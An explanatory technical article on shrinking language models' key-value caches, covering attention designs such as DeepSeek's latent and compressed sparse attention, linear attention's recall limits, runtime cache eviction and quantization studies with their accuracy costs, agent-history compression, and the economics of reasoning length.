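An agent works in steps, such as running a command and reading the result, and at each step the model needs the whole history. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. The final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the earlier history needed at each step adds up to 9.9 million tokens over the whole run. Without a stored cache, the model would have to reprocess all of those tokens, which is about 50 times the work of reading the final history once.

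Providers therefore keep the cache between steps and charge less for tokens already in it. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 at $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the charge is about $2.97 for rereading the agent's history and $0.75 for everything it writes. Prices aren't the same as providers' costs, but the example shows why developers of agent models work so hard on the cache.

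While the model is writing, the cache has to be in the chip's high-bandwidth memory, where its size limits how many conversations fit in a batch. Between steps, the provider can move it to the server's ordinary memory or to disk, where space is cheaper but the cache may have to stay for days.

### Fewer values per layer

Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. The older Llama 2 13B doesn't share key-value heads and stores 0.82 megabytes per token, 2.5 times as much as Llama 3 70B.

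Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, compresses each token into one short vector per layer. Each attention head derives its keys and values from that vector with its own learned matrices. The software can merge these matrices into the calculations before and after them, so it never has to write out the full keys and values. For each token, DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 numbers per layer, 64 of which record the token's position, whereas Llama 3 70B stores 2,048. Across all layers, DeepSeek-V2's cache takes 69,120 bytes per token.

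The saving depends on the software storing the short vectors. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that, for the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite, storing the expanded keys and values instead takes 8.9 times as much memory.

### Merging neighbouring tokens

Latent attention still stores an entry for every token in every layer. A sliding window removes this growth by letting a layer see only the most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* has a window of 128 tokens in every layer, and adds merged entries for the rest of the context. Each merged entry is a weighted average of the vectors *c* of neighbouring tokens:

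**merged entry = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ, with weights that sum to 1**

The model computes the weights from the tokens themselves, separately for each number in the vector, so an informative token can count for more than the tokens around it.

V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention keeps one entry for every 4 tokens, and Heavily Compressed Attention keeps one for every 128. V4 also stores most values at 8 bits. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of its predecessor V3.2's, and V4-Flash's is 7%. DeepSeek says V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common 16-bit design with 8 key-value heads.

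Compressed Sparse Attention is "sparse" because it reads only the entries that score highest against the current token, 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro. A small search component, the indexer, computes the scores using a short search key that it stores for each entry.

### Sharing entries across layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shrinks the cache further with Compressed Sparse Attention 2, in which most layers use another layer's cache. A layer in Full mode makes its own entries and search keys and selects which entries to read. A layer in Reindex mode uses an earlier layer's entries but makes its own selection. A layer in Reuse mode reuses both the entries and the selection. Every layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own window of recent tokens.

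Of the model's 40 layers, the first two have only a window, and just four of the other 38 are in Full mode. Three of these are in the lower half of the model and merge tokens in pairs, and the fourth is in the upper half and keeps every token. The model therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. An entry has 512 values at 4 bits, which take 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scale factors. Its search key takes another 68 bytes. This gives

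**2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token**

DeepSeek describes this as a 437-fold reduction since its first model, V1. That implies V1 used about 389,000 bytes per token, which matches the cache formula for 95 layers with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits. The cache for a million-token context has shrunk from 389 gigabytes to 0.89. Moving it between machines over a 400-gigabit link would take 18 milliseconds instead of almost 8 seconds.

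The reduction splits into five factors:

| Change from V1 to V4.1-Flash | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that see the whole context | 95 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Latent attention: values per layer and token | 2,048 | 576 | 3.6 |
| 4-bit storage: bytes per entry, including search keys | 1,152 | 356 | 3.2 |
| Sharing across layers: separate caches | 38 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Merging tokens: entries per token | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

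Sharing across layers contributes the most, while merging contributes little because V4.1-Flash merges far fewer tokens than V4 did. DeepSeek apparently preferred a few detailed caches to many coarse ones.

### Training with a 4-bit cache

Rounding the cache to 4 bits works like rounding weights. DeepSeek applied the rounding during V4.1-Flash's post-training and describes the loss of performance as marginal. The format is nearly the same as NVFP4, but the chip doesn't need 4-bit arithmetic because it converts the values back to higher precision before using them. The windows of recent tokens stay at 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding.

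A 4-bit format also shrinks the cache of models that already use latent attention. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) cuts the cache of DeepSeek-R1 from 70,272 bytes per token to 21,960, a factor of 3.2. That is still 25 times as much as V4.1-Flash uses, so lower precision explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

The effect of all this compression on the model's ability is harder to determine. V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash overall, but it has almost twice as many parameters and better training data. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, its base model scored 45.2%, against 44.7% for V4-Flash and 51.5% for V4-Pro. It trailed V4-Pro by more on only one of the 16 text benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified, which asks factual questions. The smaller cache may have weakened the model's ability with long texts, though V4-Pro's greater size could also explain the gap.

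### Prefill and the cache on disk

Even a small cache has to be computed from the prompt, and for agents computing it is also expensive. V4.1-Flash nearly halves that computation because most of the prompt skips the upper 20 layers, a design DeepSeek calls a causal encoder-decoder.

The sliding windows complicate this because a layer's window covers the last 128 tokens, but each of those tokens depends on the 128 before it in the layer below, and so on down. To rebuild the windows of 20 layers exactly, the model would have to process 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens again. If an agent had added only a few hundred tokens since its last step, this would make up most of its prefill. DeepSeek instead uses bounded replay, which processes only the last 128 tokens and ignores the influence of earlier tokens on their windows.

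Bounded replay also saves disk space. V4's deployment stored windows on disk at the end of each prompt and each answer. These took up nearly half of the disk cache but were useful only for minutes. DeepSeek now keeps recent windows in a tenth of the servers' ordinary memory and rebuilds any that have expired. Only the long-range entries stay on disk, for at least 72 hours. V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much space for these entries as V4-Flash, so its disk cache is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's, which also held windows.

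The rebuilt windows are approximate, so the model's output can depend slightly on where the stored part of a prompt ends. DeepSeek found a negligible effect on quality, but warns that approximate windows, or errors in selecting entries, could do harm in cases it hasn't tested.

### Reading less and storing less

Sparse attention saves time on each token by reading only selected cache entries, but the provider still has to store all of them because a later token may need any one. Singh therefore classes such methods as saving bandwidth but not capacity. V3.2 already used sparse attention, and its cache was still more than ten times the size of V4-Flash's.

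Sharing a cache across layers reduces the memory needed to store it, but not the amount of data read. In V4.1-Flash, each layer that uses a shared cache still has to read it. If all 38 layers read every entry at a context of a million tokens, they would read about 8.4 gigabytes for each new token, over nine times the size of the cache. That would take an H100 2.5 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth.

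With selection, the 38 layers read less than 6 megabytes of entries per token. Finding those entries means reading about 175 megabytes more, because the four layers in Full mode score every search key. Later layers in the upper half that make their own selection search only 16,384 candidates, which the first of those layers picks. Including the windows, the model reads about 183 megabytes per token, which takes 55 microseconds on an H100. That is 46 times less than without selection.

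### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention avoids a growing cache altogether. It drops the step that turns scores into weights summing to 1, which lets each head add up its whole history in one matrix *S*:

**S ← S + k vᵀ, and output = Sᵀ q**

Here *k*, *v* and *q* are the key, value and query. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes, but the values stored in it can interfere with each other. If the head has stored values *v*₁ and *v*₂ under keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ of length 1, a query equal to *k*₁ returns *v*₁ + (*k*₁ · *k*₂) *v*₂. The unwanted second term is zero only if the keys are at right angles, and in 128 dimensions at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to each other. Newer versions reduce this interference by letting old content fade and by subtracting part of what the matrix already returns for a key before writing under it.

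Most large models that use linear attention are hybrids, which keep ordinary attention in some layers. In Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, about three layers in four have a fixed-size state. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model needs up to 75% less cache than a model with latent attention in every layer, and generates text up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. It also scored better than such a model given the same training.

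Kimi's much larger K3 uses the same approach, with 69 fixed-state layers and 24 latent attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has ordinary attention in 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026).

| Model | Layers with their own long-range cache | Precision | Bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80 of 80 | 16-bit | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 of 61 | 16-bit | 70,272 | 70 GB |
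| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 16-bit | 65,536 | 66 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 16-bit | 27,648 | 28 GB |
| Kimi Linear | 7 of 27 | 16-bit | 8,064 | 8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 of 40 | 4-bit | 890 | 0.9 GB |

The table leaves out the fixed-size states, which can be large. K3's take 54 megabytes per conversation on each of eight GPUs, or about 430 megabytes in total. V4.1-Flash could store the long-range cache of a 490,000-token conversation in that space. K3 has five times as many parameters, so the comparison isn't an equal one, but a fixed-size state clearly has much less advantage over a cache that grows by only 890 bytes per token than over one that grows faster.

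Fixed-size states are also harder to reuse. Conversations that open with the same text can share the cached entries for it, because later tokens never change those entries. A fixed-size state changes with every token, so the serving software has to save copies at chosen points, and a new conversation can resume only from one of those copies.

### How much a fixed-size state forgets

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, but a model with a fixed-size state can't copy strings of unlimited length. The second result follows from a counting argument like the one for stored facts. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an arbitrary text of *n* tokens contains about 17*n* bits, so a state with fewer bits can't distinguish all such texts.

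This limit is firm, but models retain far less than it allows. K3's fixed-size states contain about 3.5 billion bits, in principle enough for 200 million tokens. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) trained small models to remember random pairs of tokens and return the second when shown the first. The models could recall about one pair for every 32 values in their state, or one for every 36 with a larger vocabulary. The number of parameters hardly affected this.

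That is roughly 0.4 bits per number in the state. If the trend holds at K3's scale, each of its fixed-state layers could recall around 44,000 pairs, which is enough for a long conversation but not for a million-token archive in which any detail might matter.

Ordinary training doesn't reach that capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with 340 million parameters, and four kinds of linear attention predicted most tokens about as well as standard attention. They did much worse at predicting a rare word that had followed the same word at least 512 tokens earlier, with a loss 0.52 to 0.85 higher (in natural logarithms). When the models had to repeat a 2,048-token passage, standard attention got 95% of the tokens right and a linear model got 56%, even though both saw the correct preceding tokens at each step.

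After training on copying, the linear model got 99.8% right on passages twice as long, so its state had already been large enough. But its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49% to 22%. A milder approach repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. Used over the last fifth of training, it closed the gap on distant repeated word pairs but made general prediction slightly worse. The models still often failed to reproduce a complete answer hidden in a long text.

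Keeping some ordinary attention solves much of the problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares 72 models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained with different proportions of linear and ordinary attention layers. General language ability barely changed with the proportion, but recall improved as ordinary attention increased. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each ordinary one to match the recall of a standard transformer.

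*DASC* (2026) tested Kimi Linear, and the results agree with this. The model found nearly every fact hidden in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. But those texts are short for an agent, and the tests had only 30 examples of each kind at each length.

### What could still go

Shrinking V4.1-Flash's cache further would save less than the earlier reductions did. With its weights mostly at 4 bits, the model needs a batch of about 5,000 conversations to make full use of an H100's arithmetic. If each conversation has 100,000 tokens of context, the caches take 445 gigabytes and the weights about 300, so removing the cache entirely would cut the memory needed about 2.5-fold. With R1's 16-bit cache, the same conversations would need 35 terabytes, the memory of 440 H100s.

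Reading the cache is also no longer the main constraint at most context lengths. At full 8-bit speed, an H100 takes about 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Reading V4.1-Flash's cache takes less time than that up to a context of about 240,000 tokens. Beyond that, searching for relevant entries takes longer than the arithmetic, so a faster search would help more than smaller entries.

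The cache could still shrink further. If all layers could share a single cache with one entry per token, it would be 2.5 times smaller, and going from 4 bits to 2 could at most halve it again, leaving about 180 bytes per token. Neither change is certain to work, and DeepSeek notes that using one selection of entries throughout a model limits its performance. The text itself takes only about 2 bytes per token, but a provider that kept only the text would have to repeat the prefill at every step.

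## What is lost when an existing model's context cache is compressed?

Most models store far more cache per token than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does, and moving them to a more compact attention design requires retraining. A provider can instead compress a finished model's cache while the model runs. Papers commonly report that 50 to 90% of the cache can be removed with little loss of accuracy, according to *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026). This holds in some settings but fails badly in others.

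### Eviction, quantization and compaction

Eviction deletes the entries of tokens that seem least useful. StreamingLLM, one of the simplest methods, keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. H2O and SnapKV use attention instead. If *k* is a token's key and *q* a query, they score token *j* (leaving out a scale factor) as

**score(j) = Σ over queries q of ( e^(q·kⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ) )**

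and keep the tokens with the highest scores. H2O adds up the attention from all queries so far, and SnapKV only from those of the last 64 tokens. Both assume that the model will go on needing the tokens it has recently attended to.

Quantization keeps every token but stores its key and value in fewer bits. One such method, KIVI, goes down to 2 bits per number without retraining. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, also proved how close their method comes to the best possible one. They first apply a random rotation to each vector, which spreads any outliers over all its coordinates, so that each coordinate follows nearly the same bell curve whatever the vector was. They then round each coordinate to a grid that is optimal for that curve. For a vector of length 1 stored at *b* bits per coordinate, the average squared error is at most

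**2.7 ÷ 4^b**

while no method can get below 1 ÷ 4^b on the hardest vectors. Each extra bit divides the error by four, so a perfect method could reach the same error with at most about 0.7 bits fewer per number. In Zandieh and colleagues' own tests, 3.5 bits left the model's quality unchanged and 2.5 bits lowered it slightly. That shrinks a 16-bit cache 4.6- to 6.4-fold. Going much further would require a method that exploits patterns in real keys and values, which the bound ignores.

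Compaction replaces a long cache with a few synthetic entries that mimic it. Cartridges, a method from 2025, learns these entries by gradient descent from synthetic conversations about a document. That is too slow to do while a user waits. Attention matching, which Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, tested alongside eviction, is much quicker. It keeps some of the original keys and adds a number β to each one's score, so that for a set of sample queries

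**Σ e^(q·kⱼ + βⱼ) over the kept tokens ≈ Σ e^(q·kⱼ) over all tokens**

If one key replaces ten identical ones, for example, its β is ln 10, or about 2.3. The method then computes new values that reproduce the original attention outputs as closely as possible.

### Why no method works for every text

Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that a cache has to grow at least as fast as the context if it must work for arbitrary data. For *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, any algorithm that reliably computes attention needs memory proportional to *n* × *d* bits, as long as *d* is at least proportional to log *n*. This is true even if the output only has to be correct to within a fixed percentage.

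The proof uses attention to send a message. Alice has a table of *n* × *d* bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. A known theorem shows that if she can send only one message, its length must be proportional to the size of the whole table. Alice feeds *n* tokens to the attention algorithm. Their keys, which Bob also knows, are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the value of token *i* is row *i* of her table. She then sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory. Bob enters a query that is a large multiple of key *i*, so almost all the attention falls on token *i* and the output is close to row *i*. Bob can therefore read any bit in the table, so the memory must be at least as long as the message the theorem requires.

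This limit is firm, but it doesn't rule out a 32-fold saving, even for arbitrary data. Alice's table has one bit for each of its *n* × *d* positions, whereas a 16-bit cache uses 32 bits for each (16 for the key and 16 for the value). Real text is far more predictable, so it may allow a larger saving.

In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked how much the loss from compression depends on knowing what the model will look for later. A query-aware compressor knows the distribution of future queries, and a query-agnostic one doesn't. Suppose a cache holds the phone numbers of 1,000 people, one per entry, and the compressed cache has room for 100. If the compressor knows that all later questions will concern a particular 100 people, it can keep their numbers and the model can still answer every question. Without that knowledge, keeping the latest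 100 would fail every question about the other 900, while choosing 100 at random would give each question a 10% chance of being answered. No rule can guarantee a better chance for every question, because with 100 places for 1,000 people, the average chance of being kept is at most 10%.

The general theorem applies when attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens. If the compressor keeps *K* entries, the best error it can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

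**query-agnostic: (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …) ÷ K**

**query-aware: (the sum of every λ after the first K/3) ÷ K**

Each λ measures how much the tokens differ in their effect on the attention output along one direction, and the λs are ordered from largest to smallest. A query-aware compressor can preserve the most important directions exactly and make errors only in the rest. A query-agnostic one can't guarantee a better rate than random sampling, even if it only halves the context's length. The theorem covers compaction as well as eviction, since it allows the compressor to create new entries.

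This result describes the worst case, and people don't choose real questions to defeat a compressor. Haverbeck and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Qwen3-32B on very long documents, removing about 95% of the cache. Random sampling and SnapKV both scored 34.3%, compared with 37.0% for the full cache. The standard errors were more than 4 points, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between any of the methods.

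### Can 50 to 90% of the cache go?

Many benchmarks place the question at the end of the text, so the compressor sees it before deciding what to keep. This makes the task much easier, but it defeats most of the purpose of keeping a compressed cache, which is to process a document once and answer many different questions about it.

Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing six eviction methods with the question visible and with it hidden. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and evicted 25 to 90% of the cache. The main test was RULER, in which a model has to find and combine facts hidden in long filler text. As a baseline they took the best of three trivial rules, usually StreamingLLM's. The table gives each method's average lead over that baseline in percentage points:

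| Method | What decides which tokens stay | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | How far a key points away from the average key | +17.1 | +18.3 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +9.5 | +19.8 |
| AdaKV | SnapKV's scores, with a separate budget for each head | −1.8 | +15.4 |
| Expected Attention | A prediction of future attention | −5.1 | −2.7 |
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | −6.6 | +13.2 |

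With the question hidden, SnapKV did worse than keeping only the start and end of the context. Its 64-token window normally contains the question, so its scores mostly show which tokens are relevant to that question. The sixth method, H2O, also did badly, but Luo and colleagues withdrew its ranking because it needs different attention software. That software alone cut an uncompressed model's score from 90% to 61%.

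KeyDiff doesn't use queries, yet it beat the trivial rules in 31 of 36 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because RULER's filler is very repetitive and its questions are about whatever stands out, so a rule that keeps unusual tokens happens to suit them. On LongBench, which uses more natural text, KeyDiff's lead shrank to 2 to 9 points for two of the models and disappeared for the third, while other methods caught up.

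The amount that can go also depends on the test. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, rank entries by how much their removal would change the model's next-token probabilities, which they estimate without running the model again. They compared this method with five others, including SnapKV, on Qwen3-8B and two other models. These are the Qwen3-8B scores:

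| Share of cache evicted | LongBench, SnapKV | LongBench, new method | RULER (16,000 tokens), SnapKV | RULER (16,000 tokens), new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 48.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| 25% | 47.0 | 48.0 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 47.9 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| 75% | 40.7 | 47.4 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| 90% | 32.2 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 56.7 |

With the best method, evicting half or even three quarters of the cache lowers the LongBench score by about a point. On RULER, evicting half lowers the score by 6 points, and evicting 90% lowers it by at least 23. These figures may also overstate how well a compressed cache works when it is reused for other questions, because the new method decides which entries to keep using the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. The common claim is therefore reasonable at its lower end, for ordinary documents and a known question, but every method scores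 much worse when 90% of the cache is evicted.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

Compression can also do damage that accuracy scores don't show. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on a problem without compression, compressed the cache of that reasoning, and then had the model answer and explain its answer. They tested KIVI at 2 bits and ten eviction methods that each kept only 256 tokens. A language model judged whether each explanation supported the answer, and agreed with a human checker about 95% of the time.

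Ai and colleagues found that compressing the cache with SnapKV cut accuracy on AIME from 67% to 50% and raised the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 4% to 66%. Among problems that the model answered correctly both with and without compression, and where its original reasoning was sound, the reasoning became faulty in 65% of cases with SnapKV and 4% with KIVI. In nearly all of the faulty explanations with SnapKV, the model had started from the answer and made up a justification for it.

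Compression also made the model easier to mislead. On clinical calculations, compressing the cache with SnapKV lowered accuracy by only 4 points. But when a wrong answer was inserted into its reasoning, the model kept its original answer 65% of the time with SnapKV and 96% with the full cache.

The set-up exaggerates the danger, however, because finished reasoning usually contains the answer, and a model that has lost nearly everything else can still copy it. Ai and colleagues also tested the more realistic case of compressing the cache while the model was still reasoning. SnapKV's accuracy on AIME 2026 then dropped from 57% to 27%, and none of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, so accuracy alone revealed the damage. A larger cache budget helps, although on AIME the explanations remained worse than without compression at every size tested, up to 8,192 tokens.

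KIVI probably did so much better because it keeps some information about every token. But on RULER questions that depend on exact details in 32,000 tokens of context, it scored only 64%, compared with 79% for the full cache.

### Compressing an agent's history

An agent's context arrives one step at a time, and a search result may matter only many steps later. The compressor therefore has to work without knowing future queries, which is the harder of Haverbeck's two settings. But with an agent, unlike with a fixed document, the provider can delay compression briefly to see what the model looks up next.

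Liu and colleagues tested this with agents that search for hard-to-find facts, compressing each finished turn to a fifth of its length. Qwen3.5-4B answered 46% of questions correctly with a full cache. Accuracy fell to 33% with eviction right after each turn, using queries the model produced while repeating the turn to itself. It was 44% when eviction waited one turn and used the queries the model produced during that turn. Attention matching did no better than eviction overall, perhaps because fitting entries closely to a few sample queries helps little when later queries differ. On a second test, in which the agent had to collect many facts into a table, even delayed eviction lowered the score from 45 to 37.

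With Qwen3.5-27B, delayed eviction cut the peak cache size 3.5-fold and barely changed accuracy (52.0% against 52.5%). The smaller cache allowed batches of 32 conversations instead of 8. In a simulation that used measured decoding times, throughput rose from 217 to 717 questions an hour, and to 918 with attention matching. But the agent needed 31 turns on average instead of 18. In the tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, one form of eviction raised the share of searches that nearly repeated an earlier one from 12% to 21%. The agents seem to have kept their accuracy partly by looking up again what the compressor had deleted. An agent couldn't do this for observations it can't repeat, such as the contents of a file it has since changed.

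Three methods from September 2026 use the structure of an agent's work to choose what to keep:

- Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StepKV*, score whole steps. A step scores higher if it returned usable and new information and lower if it repeated an earlier action, and it gains credit when later observations overlap with its own. Each token's rank combines its step's score with its own attention score.
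- Liu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKV*, found that a model's queries differ systematically between thinking, calling a tool and reading the result. SnapKV-style windows see only the current activity, so AgentKV keeps a few recent queries from each kind and scores tokens against all of them.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActKV*, keep the entries the model attends to while writing its actions, and enlarge the cache when the model's confidence in its next tokens declines.

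| Method | Model and task | Cache kept | Score with full cache | Score compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepKV | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 50% | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| StepKV | Same | 20% | 26.4 | 18.1 |
| AgentKV | Qwen3-32B, retail customer service | about 36% | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| AgentKV | Same | about 24% | 53.5 | 42.1 |
| AgentKV | Same | about 12% | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| ActKV | Four models, household and shopping tasks | 26% of peak | 100 (as the reference) | 98.5 |

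All three clearly beat the general-purpose methods they were compared with. H2O scored only 1.5 on HotpotQA with a fifth of the cache. AgentKV beat R-KV, an eviction method for reasoning models, by 5.5 points on average, and raised throughput by up to 1.8-fold over a full cache. ActKV raised the number of tasks finished per hour about 3.6-fold, although its agents processed about 10% more tokens per task.

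Performance can collapse suddenly as the cache shrinks. In the retail test, shrinking it about 2.8-fold lowered the score by 3 points, 4-fold by 11, and 8-fold by 45. Other tasks depend little on the history. In an airline customer-service test, where the latest tool result often shows everything relevant, an agent using StreamingLLM solved 23 of 50 tasks with only 512 tokens in the cache, against 22 with the full cache. A three- to fourfold reduction looks realistic for many agents, but a provider can't know in advance which tasks it will harm.

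### Summarising the history in text

Agents can already shrink their context in a cruder way, by writing a summary of the history and continuing from that. This can shrink the cache by much more than fourfold. For example, replacing a history of 200,000 tokens with a summary of 5,000 shrinks it 40-fold. At Kimi K3's prices, rereading the full history costs 6 cents a step, while writing the summary costs 7.5 cents once and rereading it costs 0.15 cents a step. Even if the model has to read the whole history once more to write the summary, the summary pays for itself by the third step.

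A summary also works with any model, and people can read and correct it. The agent can save the original text on disk and search it later, so a detail missing from the summary isn't necessarily lost. But the model has to process the new text from scratch, because none of the old cache after the opening instructions can be reused. Wang and colleagues note that agents therefore summarise only occasionally, such as when the context window is nearly full.

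Eviction preserves exact wording where it keeps tokens. The kept entries also carry some information about the deleted ones, because the model computed them from the whole context. But eviction chooses tokens by attention patterns, while a model writing a summary can consider the task and what is likely to matter next. The counting argument applies to both methods, since neither a smaller cache nor a short summary can preserve all of a long stretch of arbitrary data. Eviction works on the cache and summarising works on the text, so an agent can compress its cache at every step and still summarise occasionally.

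### Models whose caches are already small

Most of these tests used models with large caches. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the query-visibility audit, stores 131,072 bytes per token at 16 bits. Evicting three quarters of the cache leaves the equivalent of about 33,000 bytes per token, still 37 times what V4.1-Flash stores without eviction.

Models with compact cache designs already have many of these savings, so compression gains them less. V4.1-Flash stores its entries at about 4.5 bits per number, counting scale factors. Going to 3.5 bits would shrink its cache about 1.3-fold, compared with 4.6-fold for a 16-bit cache. V4.1-Flash also reads only selected entries for each token, so eviction would save less reading time. Its cache is also a smaller part of total memory. With 5,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, evicting three quarters of the cache would cut total memory 1.8-fold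 for V4.1-Flash, compared with 3.9-fold for DeepSeek-R1 with a 16-bit cache.

Models that already limit their caches provide some direct evidence. The online compaction study by Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which both have layers with smaller memories, and compressed only the full-attention layers. Throughput still rose 3.3- to 4.2-fold for Qwen3.5-27B, but only 1.5- to 1.7-fold for Gemma-4-31B. Wang and colleagues found that ActKV's accuracy advantage over other eviction methods was smaller on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than on Qwen3. They suggest that GPT-OSS may tolerate eviction less well because half of its layers already attend to only a short window. V4.1-Flash limits its cache much more than any of these models. Each of its few remaining entries serves many layers, so wrongly deleting one would probably do more harm.

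## How few tokens does a task need?

Compressing the cache lowers the cost of each token, and a task can also become cheaper if the model needs fewer tokens to finish it. At $10 per million output tokens, a problem that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning costs 30 cents. Solving it in 10,000 tokens at the same price costs 10 cents.

For agents, the saving can be more than proportional. The agent in the earlier example took 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each and reread 9.9 million tokens of history in all. If it did the same job in 50 such steps, it would reread 2.45 million, about a quarter as many.

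### Ord and Denain on the cost of long outputs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress has depended on using more tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an older model that he takes to be its base. Reinforcement learning (RL), which here means rewarding a model for correct answers, made the model somewhat better at a given length of output and also taught it to make good use of outputs up to 30 times as long. On the hardest MATH problems, the first effect added 6 percentage points to the score and the second added 28, or 82% of the gain. Longer outputs accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of these longer outputs recurs every time the model is used.

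Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the returns to inference compute and RL compute. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Scaling RL was still worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training, but once RL uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning.

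In a February 2026 reply, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that new abilities often arrive with long outputs, but argued that the cost of any given ability then falls quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost.

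The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. GPT-5.2 is probably the larger model, since o4-mini was the small model of its generation, though OpenAI doesn't publish model sizes. Reasoning effort also differed, set to high for o4-mini and low for GPT-5.2. A model near the highest score it can reach uses many tokens to gain the last few points, while a stronger model can reach the same score before extra tokens start to help less. A threefold cut in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the low end of Denain's rough trend of 5- to 10-fold.

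The two arguments are compatible, because Ord is mostly writing about the best models at each moment and Denain about a fixed capability. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. Ord's figures also suggest that more RL shortens the reasoning needed for a fixed score. He estimates that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its score on two benchmarks, which would be consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL. If that ratio holds, using RL to cut tokens tenfold would take 100 times as much of it, which few developers could now afford.

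Denain doubts that the ratio is so fixed. Ord read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can improve the ratio. In one study, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

### Training a model to be brief

The usual way to shorten reasoning is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward during RL. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* combines this with an effort setting, a number *b* from 1 to 100 that appears in the model's instructions. For an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens, the penalty is

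**the smaller of C and k(b) × ℓ ÷ L, where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)**

*L* is a reference length, *C* caps the penalty, and *b_min* is the lowest effort used in training. *k₀* sets the overall pressure to be brief, and τ sets how quickly that pressure fades as effort rises. The training software compares each answer only with others written at the same effort.

DeepSeek chose the exponential form because of how the benefit of further reasoning changes with length. Reasoning is at its best length when one more token would raise the chance of success by as much as it would add to the penalty. If that benefit shrinks exponentially as reasoning continues, each extra point of effort adds the same number of tokens to the best length. That number is larger for problems where the benefit shrinks slowly, so the model can use more tokens on them at the same effort setting.

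Going from effort 25 to effort 100 takes about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The gain depends on the task, as figures in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show:

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
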